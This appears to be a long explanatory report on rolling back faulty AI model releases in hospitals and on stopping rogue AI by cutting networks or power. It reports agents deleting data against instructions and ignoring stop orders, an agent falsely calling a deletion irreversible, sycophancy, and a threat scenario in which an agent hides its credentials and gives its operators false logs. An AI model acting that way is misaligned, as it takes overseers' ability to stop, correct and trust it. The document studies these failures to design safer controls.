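The rule against rollback attacks also blocks legitimate rollbacks. If release 8 confuses milligrams with micrograms and release 7 did not, the supplier will want its customers to return to release 7, but their servers will reject it because its number is lower. The usual solution is to reissue the contents of release 7 as release 9. In TUF, servers check the version numbers of the signed lists, not of the weights, so the supplier only has to sign a higher-numbered list that points to the old file.

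Suppose all four hospitals installed release 8 on Monday at 10:00, and a network cut isolates one of them on Thursday. The table shows what happens at each hospital under the earlier rules for a cut, with a timestamp file that lasts 24 hours.

| Time | Three connected hospitals | Cut-off hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 10:00 | Running release 8 | Link fails; still running release 8 |
| 10:10 | Supplier finds the fault; agents stop on its order | Ten-minute lease ends; agents stop writing but still summarise notes |
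| 11:30 | Release 9 arrives; agents start writing again | Summaries still come from release 8 |
| 18:00 | Normal work on release 9 | Eight-hour lease ends; summaries stop |
| Friday 10:00 | Normal work on release 9 | Last timestamp file has expired |
| 15:00 | Normal work on release 9 | Link returns; servers install release 9 |

The connected hospitals lose 80 minutes of the agents' work, and the cut-off hospital loses nearly 29 hours. That hospital may have had the right weights on its own disks the whole time, left over from before Monday, but its servers would not have loaded them as release 7.

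But if the hospital has kept those weights, it needs only the new signed list, which may be just a few kilobytes. A satellite phone or a courier with a memory stick can deliver it. *RFC 9124*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's guidance on updating small connected devices, includes a similar instruction for a device to install an update it has already stored.

The supplier could also sign the fallback in advance. If it numbers its releases in tens, it can send out release 80 with a sealed list that presents the old weights as release 81. Staff at a cut-off hospital could use the list if they found a fault in release 80 themselves, and release 90 would still install normally afterwards. A thief who opened the sealed list could force a return to the old weights, so the method is safe only while the old weights have no serious known flaw.

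Device makers have another solution, a security counter separate from the version number, which Ban describes in *Rollback protection in TF-M secure boot*. The supplier raises the counter only when a release fixes a security flaw, and a device accepts any release whose counter is at least as high as its own. If releases 7 and 8 both carry the value 3, the hospital can switch between them without asking anybody. If release 8 also fixes a security flaw and so carries the value 4, the hospital cannot go back to release 7 after installing release 8.

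A version counter can only set the oldest release a device may run, so it can't block a faulty newest release while allowing the one before it. A check against a list of approved releases can block just the faulty one. On small devices that run its software, Microsoft combines a one-way fuse, which blocks every release before a given version, with attestation, a check that can reject a single release. A device that passes receives certificates that last 24 hours and must then repeat the check, so a network cut longer than a day leaves even a healthy device without valid certificates.

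Version numbers also make a fast-forward attack possible, in which somebody who has stolen signing keys publishes a release with a very high number, such as 9,999. Servers then refuse every genuine release because its lower number looks like an attempt to go backwards. TUF lets the supplier recover by replacing the stolen keys, which makes each server delete its stored version numbers. A server that was offline through several key changes can work through them in order, because each new set of keys is signed with the previous set.

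### What a hospital can restore without a link

The safest preparation is to keep the previous release on a spare disk at the site. Downloading 500 gigabytes of weights over a link of one gigabit a second takes about 67 minutes, or about 11 hours if ten servers each fetch their own copy over the same link. The group should also keep the instructions, tool settings and conversion programs it used with that release, since agents adjusted for release 8 may not work properly with release 7.

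Many devices can return to an earlier software version without a network connection or staff if an update fails. They have two storage slots, one for the working software and one for the update. After installing an update, the device starts from the second slot and runs a health check. If the check fails or never runs, the device goes back to the first slot.

Any automatic return to the earlier version has to happen before a one-way counter is raised. Ban advises raising the counter only after a test run and a successful health check, because otherwise the device would reject its own fallback version. Silicon Labs' *Firmware Fallback with Anti-Rollback* similarly describes writing the new version number to permanent memory only once the firmware is known to work. The hardware may allow only a limited number of increases, as with chip licences.

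A health check easily detects software that crashes or answers too slowly, but not a model that promptly writes a grammatical prescription with the wrong unit. To detect that error, the check would have to include enough test prescriptions with known answers. If a fault affects one prescription in 1,000, 500 random tests have a 39% chance of including it, and 3,000 have a 95% chance. Even 3,000 tests would miss a fault that arises only with a drug that isn't in the test set. The Pentagon's evaluators do something closer to this before they approve a Claude model. They test it on prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with earlier results and people's answers, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

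Staff may take days to notice a behavioural fault, so the hospital needs to be able to restore the older version for days after the health check. It could leave the counter unchanged for two weeks, but an attacker could also reinstall the older version during that time.

Staff can also carry a whole release in on a disk. The Update Framework (TUF) suits this well because it checks the files' signatures, not where the files came from, so a disk works as well as a server. But the signed lists on the disk must still be valid when they arrive. If the timestamp file expires after 24 hours and the courier takes 30, the servers will reject the release.

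The expiry date also guards against an honest mistake. Suppose the hospital had been cut off while running release 7, and a courier brought last week's disk with release 8 on it. The number is higher and the signature is genuine, so the servers would accept the faulty release as the newest. *RFC 9124* treats this as an attack on devices that have been offline for a long time. An expiry date stops it if the device has a reliable clock. Otherwise somebody has to confirm the delivery with the supplier, perhaps by telephone.

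### GPT-4o: a fault that the tests missed

In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, over a network connection that worked throughout. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It watched the early signs for two days and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

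Users therefore had the faulty model for about four days, and reinstalling the old one took only a quarter of that time. OpenAI's standard tests had looked good before release, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

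This is strong evidence that a behavioural fault can get through serious testing, since OpenAI had far more testers and data than a hospital would. It is weaker evidence about how long a rollback has to take, because ChatGPT had to keep answering users during the change, whereas the hospital group can halt its agents first. If the group didn't halt them, they would make another 345,600 entries during a 24-hour rollback.

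Changing the system prompt is useful to a hospital cut off from the network because it needs no new weights. Staff could add an instruction to copy every unit exactly as written. They couldn't be sure it worked without testing it, so this fix suits summaries that a doctor will read better than entries that go straight into the records.

### CrowdStrike: machines that couldn't receive the repair

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty data file for Falcon, a program that runs deep inside Windows to detect attacks. Intelligent Tech Channels puts the first crashes at 04:09 UTC. CrowdStrike issued a repair 79 minutes after the faulty file, according to *CrowdStrike failure*. By then, many of the affected machines were crashing each time they started Windows. More than eight million machines were affected, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led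 to mass IT outage*.

After CrowdStrike's faulty update, the network was up and a repaired file was available, but a machine that crashed during start-up might not stay on long enough to download it. CrowdStrike's *Windows crashes related to Falcon Sensor* (2024) advised customers to restart each machine so it could try to download the repaired file, preferably over a cable, which connects faster than Wi-Fi. If the machine crashed again, somebody had to start it in a limited mode and delete the faulty file by hand. Ten days after the update, about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were back online, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

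An update alone can therefore cut a machine off from the network. If a bad release did this to the hospital group's 40 servers and each repair took 15 minutes, one technician would need ten hours, plus travel time between four sites. With two storage slots, a machine could have kept the previous data file and gone back to it after two failed starts. It would probably have recovered without any network, since even a crude health check can detect a crash.

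The update also went to many machines at once, so a fault on the first ones could not be caught before the rest received it. The hospital group could install each release at one site and wait a few days before installing it at the others. In the example, that would have exposed ten servers to release 8 on Monday instead of 40.

### Swapping a model on a classified network

Installing a different model can be quick even on an isolated network. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reported in March 2026 that the swap itself takes minutes, and quoted a source close to Palantir, the contractor that hosts Claude on secure military networks, who called it simple. This is the account of one anonymous source with an interest in the answer, but it fits the court's finding that each Claude model completely replaces the previous one.

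The work around the swap takes far longer, because a replacement has to pass security reviews and staff have to disconnect each program built on the old model one at a time. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, told the magazine that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes "months and months and months". Going back to an already approved version should avoid most of this work, provided the approval is still valid. Operators of isolated networks therefore have good reason to keep the last approved version and not let its approval lapse.

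Kahn also expects people to keep checking for Claude's characteristic mistakes even though its replacement makes different ones. The same could happen after a rollback, when nurses who had learned to look for release 8's errors would have to remember release 7's.

### Checkpoints and the domino effect

None of this corrects the more than one million entries release 8 wrote between Monday and Thursday, at one a second for each hospital. The ten-minute lease limits the damage after the link fails, but the clean-up has to go back to the day the group installed the release.

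Computer scientists have long studied how to return a running system to an earlier state. The basic tool is a checkpoint, a saved copy of a program's state. If the program fails, it restarts from the copy. This works well for one program on its own. Elnozahy, Alvisi, Wang and Johnson's 2002 survey of rollback recovery explains why restarting this way is harder for programs that exchange messages.

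Two agents might each save a checkpoint every ten minutes, the pharmacy agent starting on the hour and the discharge agent five minutes later. At 10:28 the pharmacy agent fails and returns to its 10:20 checkpoint, which has no record of a message it sent the discharge agent at 10:24. The discharge agent now holds a message that, according to the pharmacy agent's restored records, was never sent, so it has to go back too. Its 10:25 checkpoint already includes the message, so it returns to 10:15. That undoes a message it sent at 10:18, which the pharmacy agent had received before its 10:20 checkpoint, so the pharmacy agent has to return to 10:10. With enough messages in both directions, the rollbacks can continue until both agents are back at the beginning, which engineers call the domino effect.

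To avoid a chain of rollbacks, the agents can save their checkpoints together, so that no saved state includes a message that another saved state lacks. They can also log every message and replay the log after a failure. In *Optimistic Recovery in Distributed Systems* (1985), Strom and Yemini let programs keep running while the log was still being written to disk. Each program tracked which other programs' states its own depended on. If a crash destroyed part of the log, only the programs that depended on the lost part had to roll back.

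These methods assume that the original work was correct and that a crash interrupted it. Release 8 made errors without crashing, so replaying its messages would bring those errors back. Language models also often give different answers to the same input, so an exact replay has to reuse the recorded answers instead of running the model again.

The record of dependencies is more useful to the hospital than the replay. If every entry records which release wrote it and which entries it used, a program can find everything that came from release 8, including a later summary that copied a wrong dose. But the program can't trace what people did after reading those entries. If a doctor read the summary on Tuesday and changed a prescription on Wednesday, nothing in the log connects the two.

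### What nobody can take back

A system that restores its own earlier state can't undo its effects on the outside world. Elnozahy and colleagues give the examples of a printer, which can't unprint a character, and a cash machine, which can't recover the money it has paid out. The system must therefore ensure, before it sends any output, that it will never need to return to a point before that output, which is known as the output commit problem. The standard solution is to hold the output until the system has safely saved everything that led to it.

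That prevents a cash machine from losing its record of a payment and making it again, but it doesn't show that the payment was correct. To guard against a faulty model, the hospital has to hold the output until something other than the model has confirmed it.

Waiting helps only if somebody finds the fault during the wait. If the records system held every entry for 30 minutes, each hospital would have about 1,800 entries waiting. When the supplier found the fault on Thursday, the group could delete those entries, but all the earlier ones since Monday would already have gone through. Holding every entry until a person had checked it would need 20 nurses at each site, as calculated earlier. So the group has to choose which actions are worth delaying.

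| Action | How far it can be reversed | Reasonable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Draft kept in separate storage | Completely | No wait |
| Routine entry in a patient's record | Staff can amend it, but somebody may have read it | No wait; label it with the release number |
| Letter or message to a patient | A second message can correct it | Staff member approves it |
| Order to an outside pharmacy | Staff can cancel it until the pharmacy dispenses the drug | Pharmacist approves it |
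| Drug given to a patient | Not at all | Nurse checks the dose against the original prescription |

The approvals need to come from people inside the hospital, because a network cut would block approvals from outside. They are also much less useful if the person approving sees only the agent's version. If the original note lists 5 micrograms but the agent proposes 5 milligrams and repeats that figure in its summary, a pharmacist who checks the dose only against the summary will approve a thousand times the intended amount.

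### Compensating actions

Where an action can't be erased, a second one may make up for it. Garcia-Molina and Salem developed this idea in *Sagas* (1987). They split a long job into a series of steps, *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on, and gave each step a compensating action, *C*₁, *C*₂ and so on. If the job has to be abandoned after three steps, the database carries out

*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃, *C*₃, *C*₂, *C*₁.

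Cancelling an airline booking is an example of compensation. The system subtracts one from the number of reserved seats. It must not restore the number from before the booking, because other customers may have booked seats since then.

The hospital group would make the same mistake if it restored Monday's backup of the patients' records, because that would erase three days of nurses' and doctors' entries along with release 8's errors. The group has to correct the agents' entries one at a time. If one in 20 concerns medication, as assumed earlier, there are about 52,000 to check across the four hospitals. At 20 seconds each, checking them would take a nurse 288 hours. A conventional program could shorten the list by comparing the unit in each entry with the unit in the original note, so that staff only have to look at the mismatches.

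Compensation also can't undo what people have already done because of a wrong entry. If a record said 5 milligrams instead of 5 micrograms, correcting it lets the next nurse give the right dose, but a patient who has already had 5 milligrams needs a doctor, and perhaps an antidote. So staff should start with patients who may already have received a wrong dose and are still at risk, and only then work through the other entries in the order they were written.

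Release 8 shouldn't carry out the corrections, since it could make the same error again. The corrections can also fail for ordinary reasons. For example, if an agent ordered a drug from an outside pharmacy just before the link broke, the cancellation can't get through, and the pharmacy may dispense the drug in the meantime. Each correction needs an identifier so that the hospital can send it repeatedly without the pharmacy cancelling two orders.

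### Undo for AI agents

In July 2025 a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying it out. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives, and Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes. The agent then wrote that the deletion couldn't be reversed. Lemkin tried the rollback function anyway and it worked. Replit later announced that it would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

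The data survived because the agent hadn't destroyed every copy. A language model can be confidently wrong about whether its own action is reversible, so operators should test the undo function themselves. They should also keep at least one backup that the agent's credentials can't delete.

Researchers have started building undo into agents. Chen, Pan and colleagues' *STRATUS* (2025) is a group of agents that repairs faults in cloud services. If an attempted repair leaves the service in a worse state, the system reverses the whole attempt and tries something else. On two sets of test faults, it succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier repair agents. The comparison was between whole systems, so the improvement can't be credited entirely to undo, but an agent that can reverse its failed repairs can try more of them with less risk of leaving the service worse off.

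*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a sandbox that saves a snapshot of the file system before a coding agent acts and restores it if the action fails. In Yan's tests, the sandbox blocked every high-risk command and recovered from every failed state. It added about 1.8 seconds, or 14.5%, to each transaction. The hospital's servers each make an entry only every ten seconds, so they could tolerate that delay.

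Both systems worked on machines that the experimenters controlled completely. They also had a clear sign of failure, such as a broken service or a command that returned an error. A wrong unit in a patient's record gives no such sign, so neither system would detect the mistake and undo it. Neither can recall a message once another organisation has received it.

### Reconnecting the cut-off hospital

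When the link returns on Friday at 15:00, the isolated hospital and the rest of the group have worked separately for 29 hours. If the servers simply picked up where they left off, release 8 could start writing again before release 9 arrived. The order of the steps is therefore important:

1. The hospital keeps the agents halted and its records system refuses anything still queued under their old permission, using the fences described earlier.
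2. The servers fetch the current signed lists and install release 9.
3. Staff delete the drafts that release 8 prepared during the cut, since the supplier has found a fault.
4. The two sides compare their records and settle any differences.
5. The control centre issues new leases, and the agents start again.

The fourth step is difficult when both sides have changed the same patient's record. Suppose a patient moved from the cut-off hospital to another on Thursday afternoon. A doctor at the second hospital raised the dose of a drug, while a nurse at the first, typing up the morning's notes, recorded that the patient had stopped taking it.

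The records system first has to detect that the two changes conflict. Timestamps aren't enough, because whoever made the later change may not have seen the earlier one. Many databases count the changes made on each side. If the record stood at (5, 3) before the cut, with five changes by the group and three by the hospital, the doctor's version is (6, 3) and the nurse's is (5, 4). Neither version includes the other's change, so a person or program has to combine them. If the nurse had seen the doctor's change first, the nurse's version would be (6, 4) and could safely replace the doctor's.

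When Amazon's Dynamo database held two diverging versions of a shopping basket, it kept every item from both so that no purchase was lost. Deleted items therefore sometimes came back. This is a minor nuisance for a shopper, but merging hospital records the same way could restart a drug that a doctor had stopped.

The right rule for merging depends on the type of entry. Allergy entries can follow Amazon's rule, because an unnecessary warning does less harm than a missing one. Doses can't be merged safely without human review. The records system should show a pharmacist both versions, with the names of the people who made them and the release number of any agent involved. The ward should then confirm the dose with a doctor before giving the drug again.

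## Cutting the network or the power as a way to stop AI

An accident cut off the fourth hospital, but operators and governments can also cut a network or power supply on purpose to contain a system they no longer trust. Isolation can stop an agent from attacking other computers or copying itself onto them, but it can also block the order to halt and any confirmation that the model has stopped.

### Halt first or isolate first

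Operators should normally halt the system, confirm that it has stopped, and only then isolate it. Staff at the hospital group's control centre would send the halt order over the working link, then watch the records systems for two minutes to check that no new entries arrived. They would then disconnect the sites only if they feared that the agents might restart and reach other organisations.

Waiting is more dangerous when an agent is sending out something that nobody can get back. If it is copying the model's 500 gigabytes of weights to an outside computer over a link of one gigabit a second, a halt within 35 seconds, like OpenAI's, stops it before 1% of the file has left. Over a 100-gigabit link, which a large data centre may have, the whole copy takes 40 seconds. A stolen password can be sent almost instantly over either link.

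An agent may also ignore an order to stop. Fortune (2026) reports that Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure AI agents behave, had told her own agent not to act without her approval. It deleted her emails in bulk anyway and ignored her repeated instructions to stop, so she had to cut it off.

The table compares the two orders of steps for the hospital group, whose agents make four entries a second across all sites. The last column assumes that an agent is also sending out files at one gigabit a second.

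| Order of steps | Entries after the decision | Data that gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Halt within 35 seconds, confirm, then isolate | 140 | 4.4 gigabytes |
| Isolate at once, with ten-minute leases | About 2,420 | Almost none |
| Isolate at once, without leases; staff reach the servers after an hour | 14,400 | Almost none |

Isolating first is therefore safe only if the servers' permission will soon expire or somebody on site can stop them. With the dosage error, the group should halt first, because the harm is inside the hospitals and cutting the network would not reduce it. If an agent is copying its own weights, isolating first is probably worth having 2,000 or so extra entries to check.

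A compromise is to block all traffic except signed stop orders going in and signed confirmations coming out. Even a narrow channel carries some risk. In July 2026, OpenAI's models reached the internet through an internal service for software packages. A stricter option is to let only the stop order through and confirm the halt another way, for example with a meter on the servers' power supply. AI chips use much more power when busy than when idle, but a meter might not reveal a small script that was still running.

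Cutting power to the servers is certain to stop the model, but it also erases the servers' working memory, which investigators may need to find out what an agent did.

Some industries build in a local stop from the start. Feldgoise and colleagues compare AI kill switches to the safety systems in refineries and chemical plants, which halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. OpenAI is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Like NVIDIA's Sentry, such stops work during a partition only if the detector and the switch are both on the model's side of the break.

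### Six responses, and how each can fail

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, examines what US authorities could do about an AI system that had escaped its operators' control. It puts the possible responses in order, with cutting the power last as the least precise and most costly.

| Rung | Response | Who would act | Why it can fail |
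|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer, deployer | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect the network voluntarily or revoke credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent has credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines outside the developer's control |
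| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchange points, the data centre's landlord | One missed path is enough to defeat it, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Disconnect the facility from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

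Operators shouldn't simply follow this ladder in order, because a developer that disconnected the network at rung 2 might be unable to send the shutdown command at rung 3.

The upper rungs can fail for four reasons: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the system has turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it, or people can't agree quickly enough that they have lost control. Colgan and colleagues point out that these problems aren't independent, because a capable system could cause all four by deceiving or coercing the people in charge. If they were independent and each had a 10% chance of occurring, all four would coincide once in 10,000 emergencies.

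Their example is deliberately less extreme than a threat to civilisation, during which officials might ignore the law. A mid-sized firm licenses a developer's closed weights, adapts the model for commercial cyber operations, and runs it as an agent in a colocation data centre, a building where companies rent space or machines. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or its hardware, so rung 3 fails.

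Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account. Nobody then has a full list of what it can reach, so rung 2 fails. It extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the defenders. It also gives the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

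A lease enforced by encrypted weights would help here, because the developer could refuse the next renewal without the firm's cooperation. The developer would still have to learn of the attacks, perhaps from a victim. The victims would also have to block the credentials the agent stole, since scripts already running on their machines can keep running without the model.

Every measure from rung 4 down requires finding the building where the AI is running. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so Colgan and colleagues expect the possible sites to be smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than training sites. A strong system may also be spread over many machines, leaving "no single plug to pull", as Axios puts it. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played US national security officials facing a cyberattack by rogue agents, and establishing who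 was behind the attack emerged as a key need. Colgan and colleagues add that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can set itself up elsewhere faster than officials can detect it and issue an order.

### Data centres that run without the grid

Data centres have batteries and generators so that a power failure doesn't interrupt their customers, and the same equipment would keep them running if someone cut grid power to stop an AI. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Several failures in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, show how this happens.

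In July 2024, a piece of equipment failed on a transmission line in Virginia, and 60 data centres using 1,500 megawatts switched to backup generators at once, according to Quartz (2026). Gottlieb, citing the state's environment agency, reports in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES* that a substation fire in Loudoun County in 2025 left data centres on backup power for several days. On 22 July 2026, data centres drawing 3.8 gigawatts dropped off the Virginia grid. Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, calls it the largest such event in the history of PJM, the region's grid operator. A power line in Ashburn had failed, and the data centres ran briefly on their generators, according to *Сбой в «Аллее дата-центров» привёл к мгновенному отключению 3 ГВт мощностей* (2026), from the Russian news site ServerNews.

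These sites are good evidence about rung 6, even though their operators were trying to keep them in service and nobody was trying to stop them. The generators would respond the same way to a deliberate power cut. If they had fuel for 48 hours, agents working at the rate of one hospital site could make another 172,800 entries after the utility cut the power, and more if a tanker delivered fuel.

Many computer rooms have an emergency power-off button, meant for fires, that cuts mains and backup power together. It works without a network, but someone has to be in the building and willing to press it, which makes it a rung 4 response.

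Disconnecting many data centres at once can also endanger other electricity users. Power stations keep generating electricity that the data centres no longer use, and grid operators have to correct the surplus quickly. The 2024 event forced emergency adjustments to prevent the failure from spreading, according to Harvard's Belfer Center. PJM is considering rules that would make large sites stay connected through brief disturbances, which would protect the grid from accidental losses but wouldn't make a deliberate cut safer.

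Cutting a building's power to stop a model is an even worse option in a hospital. The generators would start within seconds and keep the servers running, and if they didn't start, the outage would put ventilators at risk as well as stopping the servers. Staff should unplug the ten servers instead.

### Why the law is slow

Colgan and colleagues conclude that under current law, neither federal nor state officials in the US could quickly cut the power to stop an AI system. Grid rules don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing to people thousands of miles away, according to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026). Officials might eventually get a court order, but the system could copy itself elsewhere in the meantime. If the order took a day, a system with a one-gigabit-per-second link could send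 out 21 full copies of a 500-gigabyte model.

Officials can take data centres off the grid without stopping the computers, which can run on backup generators. *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026) reports that during a heatwave in July 2026, the department told data centres on the East Coast to use their generators so that residents had more power for air conditioning.

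Colgan and colleagues see the courts as the realistic option when the companies involved won't act voluntarily, and cutting grid power as a weak fallback at best. A judge could order the data centre operator to shut down the machines, which avoids the problem of backup power. But the operator has to receive the order and obey it, and the agent may be able to interfere with both.

### Shutting down the internet

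Finding one building would not be enough to stop a rogue AI that had already spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, considers three responses that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice, all of which assume a catastrophic and imminent threat.

The first option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, creating electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Buildings would protect many computers, since metal siding alone can weaken the pulse tenfold. The damage to power grids could leave people less able to fight the AI, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike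 and retaliate. Vermeer suggests that cutting power to a data centre cluster or region would probably be better when the targets are known.

The second response is to shut down the internet, for which Vermeer examines three methods:

- Withdrawing routes: the largest network companies would stop announcing how to reach the addresses they serve, much as Facebook's name servers did by accident in 2021. The government would need control of nearly all these companies at the same moment, and most are probably outside the United States.
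- Disabling domain names: 12 organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the system that turns names into numerical addresses. Nine have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day, as stored copies expired, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
- Disconnecting cables: there are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private links would still carry some.

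Even a successful shutdown would contain the AI without removing it. Any copy on a machine that still had power could keep running, and people would have to find and delete the copies without using the internet to coordinate. The hospital group would face the same problem if it isolated its servers first and had no leases.

Vermeer expects "massive economic harm" from an unprepared shutdown, and harm to people who depend on emergency services, traffic control and industrial systems. For a rough idea of the scale, the world economy produces about $300 billion of goods and services a day. If losing the internet stopped a tenth of that, the loss would be about $30 billion a day, not counting any deaths.

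The third response is to release other AI tools to use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs or to find and delete its copies. Vermeer calls these tools speculative and warns that people could lose control of them too. The tools would also need a network to spread, so they would work poorly alongside an internet shutdown.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably and that governments should plan together before a crisis. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible, and recommends preparing for the second kind by limiting what an AI could attack. One useful preparation is to make sure hospitals and utilities can run essential services without the internet, which reduces the damage a rogue AI can do and makes deliberately cutting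 the network less disruptive.

### What the kill-switch laws would require

DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in Congress in July 2026, after an OpenAI model escaped a test and hacked a technology company. The bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model's inference, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. The Homeland Security secretary would set the detailed rules through the department's cybersecurity agency, and would have to consider also requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model down or moving work to a backup or an earlier version.

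After certain incidents, the secretary could order a company to take proportionate action. The company would have to comply as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and activity data, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then verify this through an audit, remote data or an on-site inspection. A company that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

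The introduced text does not mention lost connectivity. During a partition, a company might be unable to deliver the shutdown command or confirm that it had worked. Of the listed ways to verify a shutdown, an on-site inspection is the most likely to work. Under "as soon as practicable", a company whose cable had broken would probably be excused, but so might one that had never prepared for a broken cable. The secretary could close this gap by setting a time limit for stopping, such as ten minutes with or without a connection, and letting companies choose between leases and local stops.

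The bill also leaves out some companies that might need to act. It applies only to companies that operate a model whose training computation would cost more than $100 million, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The hospital group uses its model only for its own work, so the bill wouldn't apply to it. The supplier might be covered because of its other business, but it's unclear whether it would have to be able to stop copies on customers' servers under the bill.

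The firm in the Brown example would probably be too small for the bill to apply, and the data centre's landlord doesn't offer a model. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system rather than how to stop it. That is a little unfair to this bill, which requires a technical means of stopping, but the criticism is right about their own example.

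In November, Feldgoise and colleagues still listed the bill among recent proposals, along with Senate bill S. 5417 and the order that California's governor issued on 18 September to advance the creation of an AI kill switch. They note that some of these proposals would let officials order a shutdown, while others would only require companies to be able to carry one out.

Europe's AI Act gives the switch to different people, normally the customer's staff. Article 14 requires suppliers of high-risk systems to let the people overseeing a system interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure, which must bring it to a halt in a safe state. If the hospital's system counted as high-risk and the button were on site, staff could stop it without the supplier or the link, but they would need to know that something was wrong.

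A British proposal covers communication in more detail. Tim Clement-Jones, a member of the House of Lords, proposed an amendment that would let a minister shut down a data centre or a widely used AI system when there was a catastrophic risk. Owners and suppliers would have to set up the means of shutdown in advance, keep a secure channel to the government and hold regular drills. The most serious failures to prepare could lead to up to two years in prison. *Британия хочет красную кнопку для ИИ. В крайнем случае выключат целый дата-центр* (Antipov, 2026), a report on a Russian security news site, adds that the Lords debated the amendment on 1 September but did not vote on it.

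A secure channel can still fail, but a drill with the channel switched off would show whether the shutdown depended on it.

The British government opposed the idea, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Its representative in the Lords said the bill under debate would already let ministers order a regulated organisation to stop using a dangerous model and isolate it. The government argued that shutting down a whole data centre would be too blunt, because AI systems often run in several places and data centres also host many unrelated services. It added that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available abroad.

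On 19 October the UK government proposed its own amendment, meant to help it find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, warns that the amendment would give ministers wide discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Inspections could reveal whether a foreign supplier had a working way to stop its model, but they wouldn't stop the model while the network was cut.

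### Who should give the order

Frazier and Klaassen (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act does answer these questions. The Homeland Security secretary would decide, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The Homeland Security secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred, and the action would have to be proportionate.

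The definition of a covered incident is the weakest of the three answers. It includes unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. At the illustrative rate of $5 million an hour for each hospital, the dosage error would take five hours to cause $100 million in damage across the group. But the definition also includes any case in which a model hides an action from a monitoring system or pursues a goal its developer didn't intend, even if it causes no harm. The secretary might therefore have to wait hours to act on a lethal dosage error, despite being able to act immediately on a deception that harmed no one.

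One reason for the low threshold is that a model that evades monitoring may do serious damage before anyone can measure it. An article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu calls the incidents of summer 2026 "warning shots" and cites three cases in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside companies during security tests. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) raises the opposite fear, that the switch itself would cause a catastrophe. This fear has some basis, because anyone who stole the switch in the earlier example could halt the agents at 200 hospitals.

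Mistaken orders are another danger. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the secretary would have five days to decide, but the order would stay in force throughout. If the secretary didn't reply, the request would fail. The company could also seek review in the D.C. Circuit.

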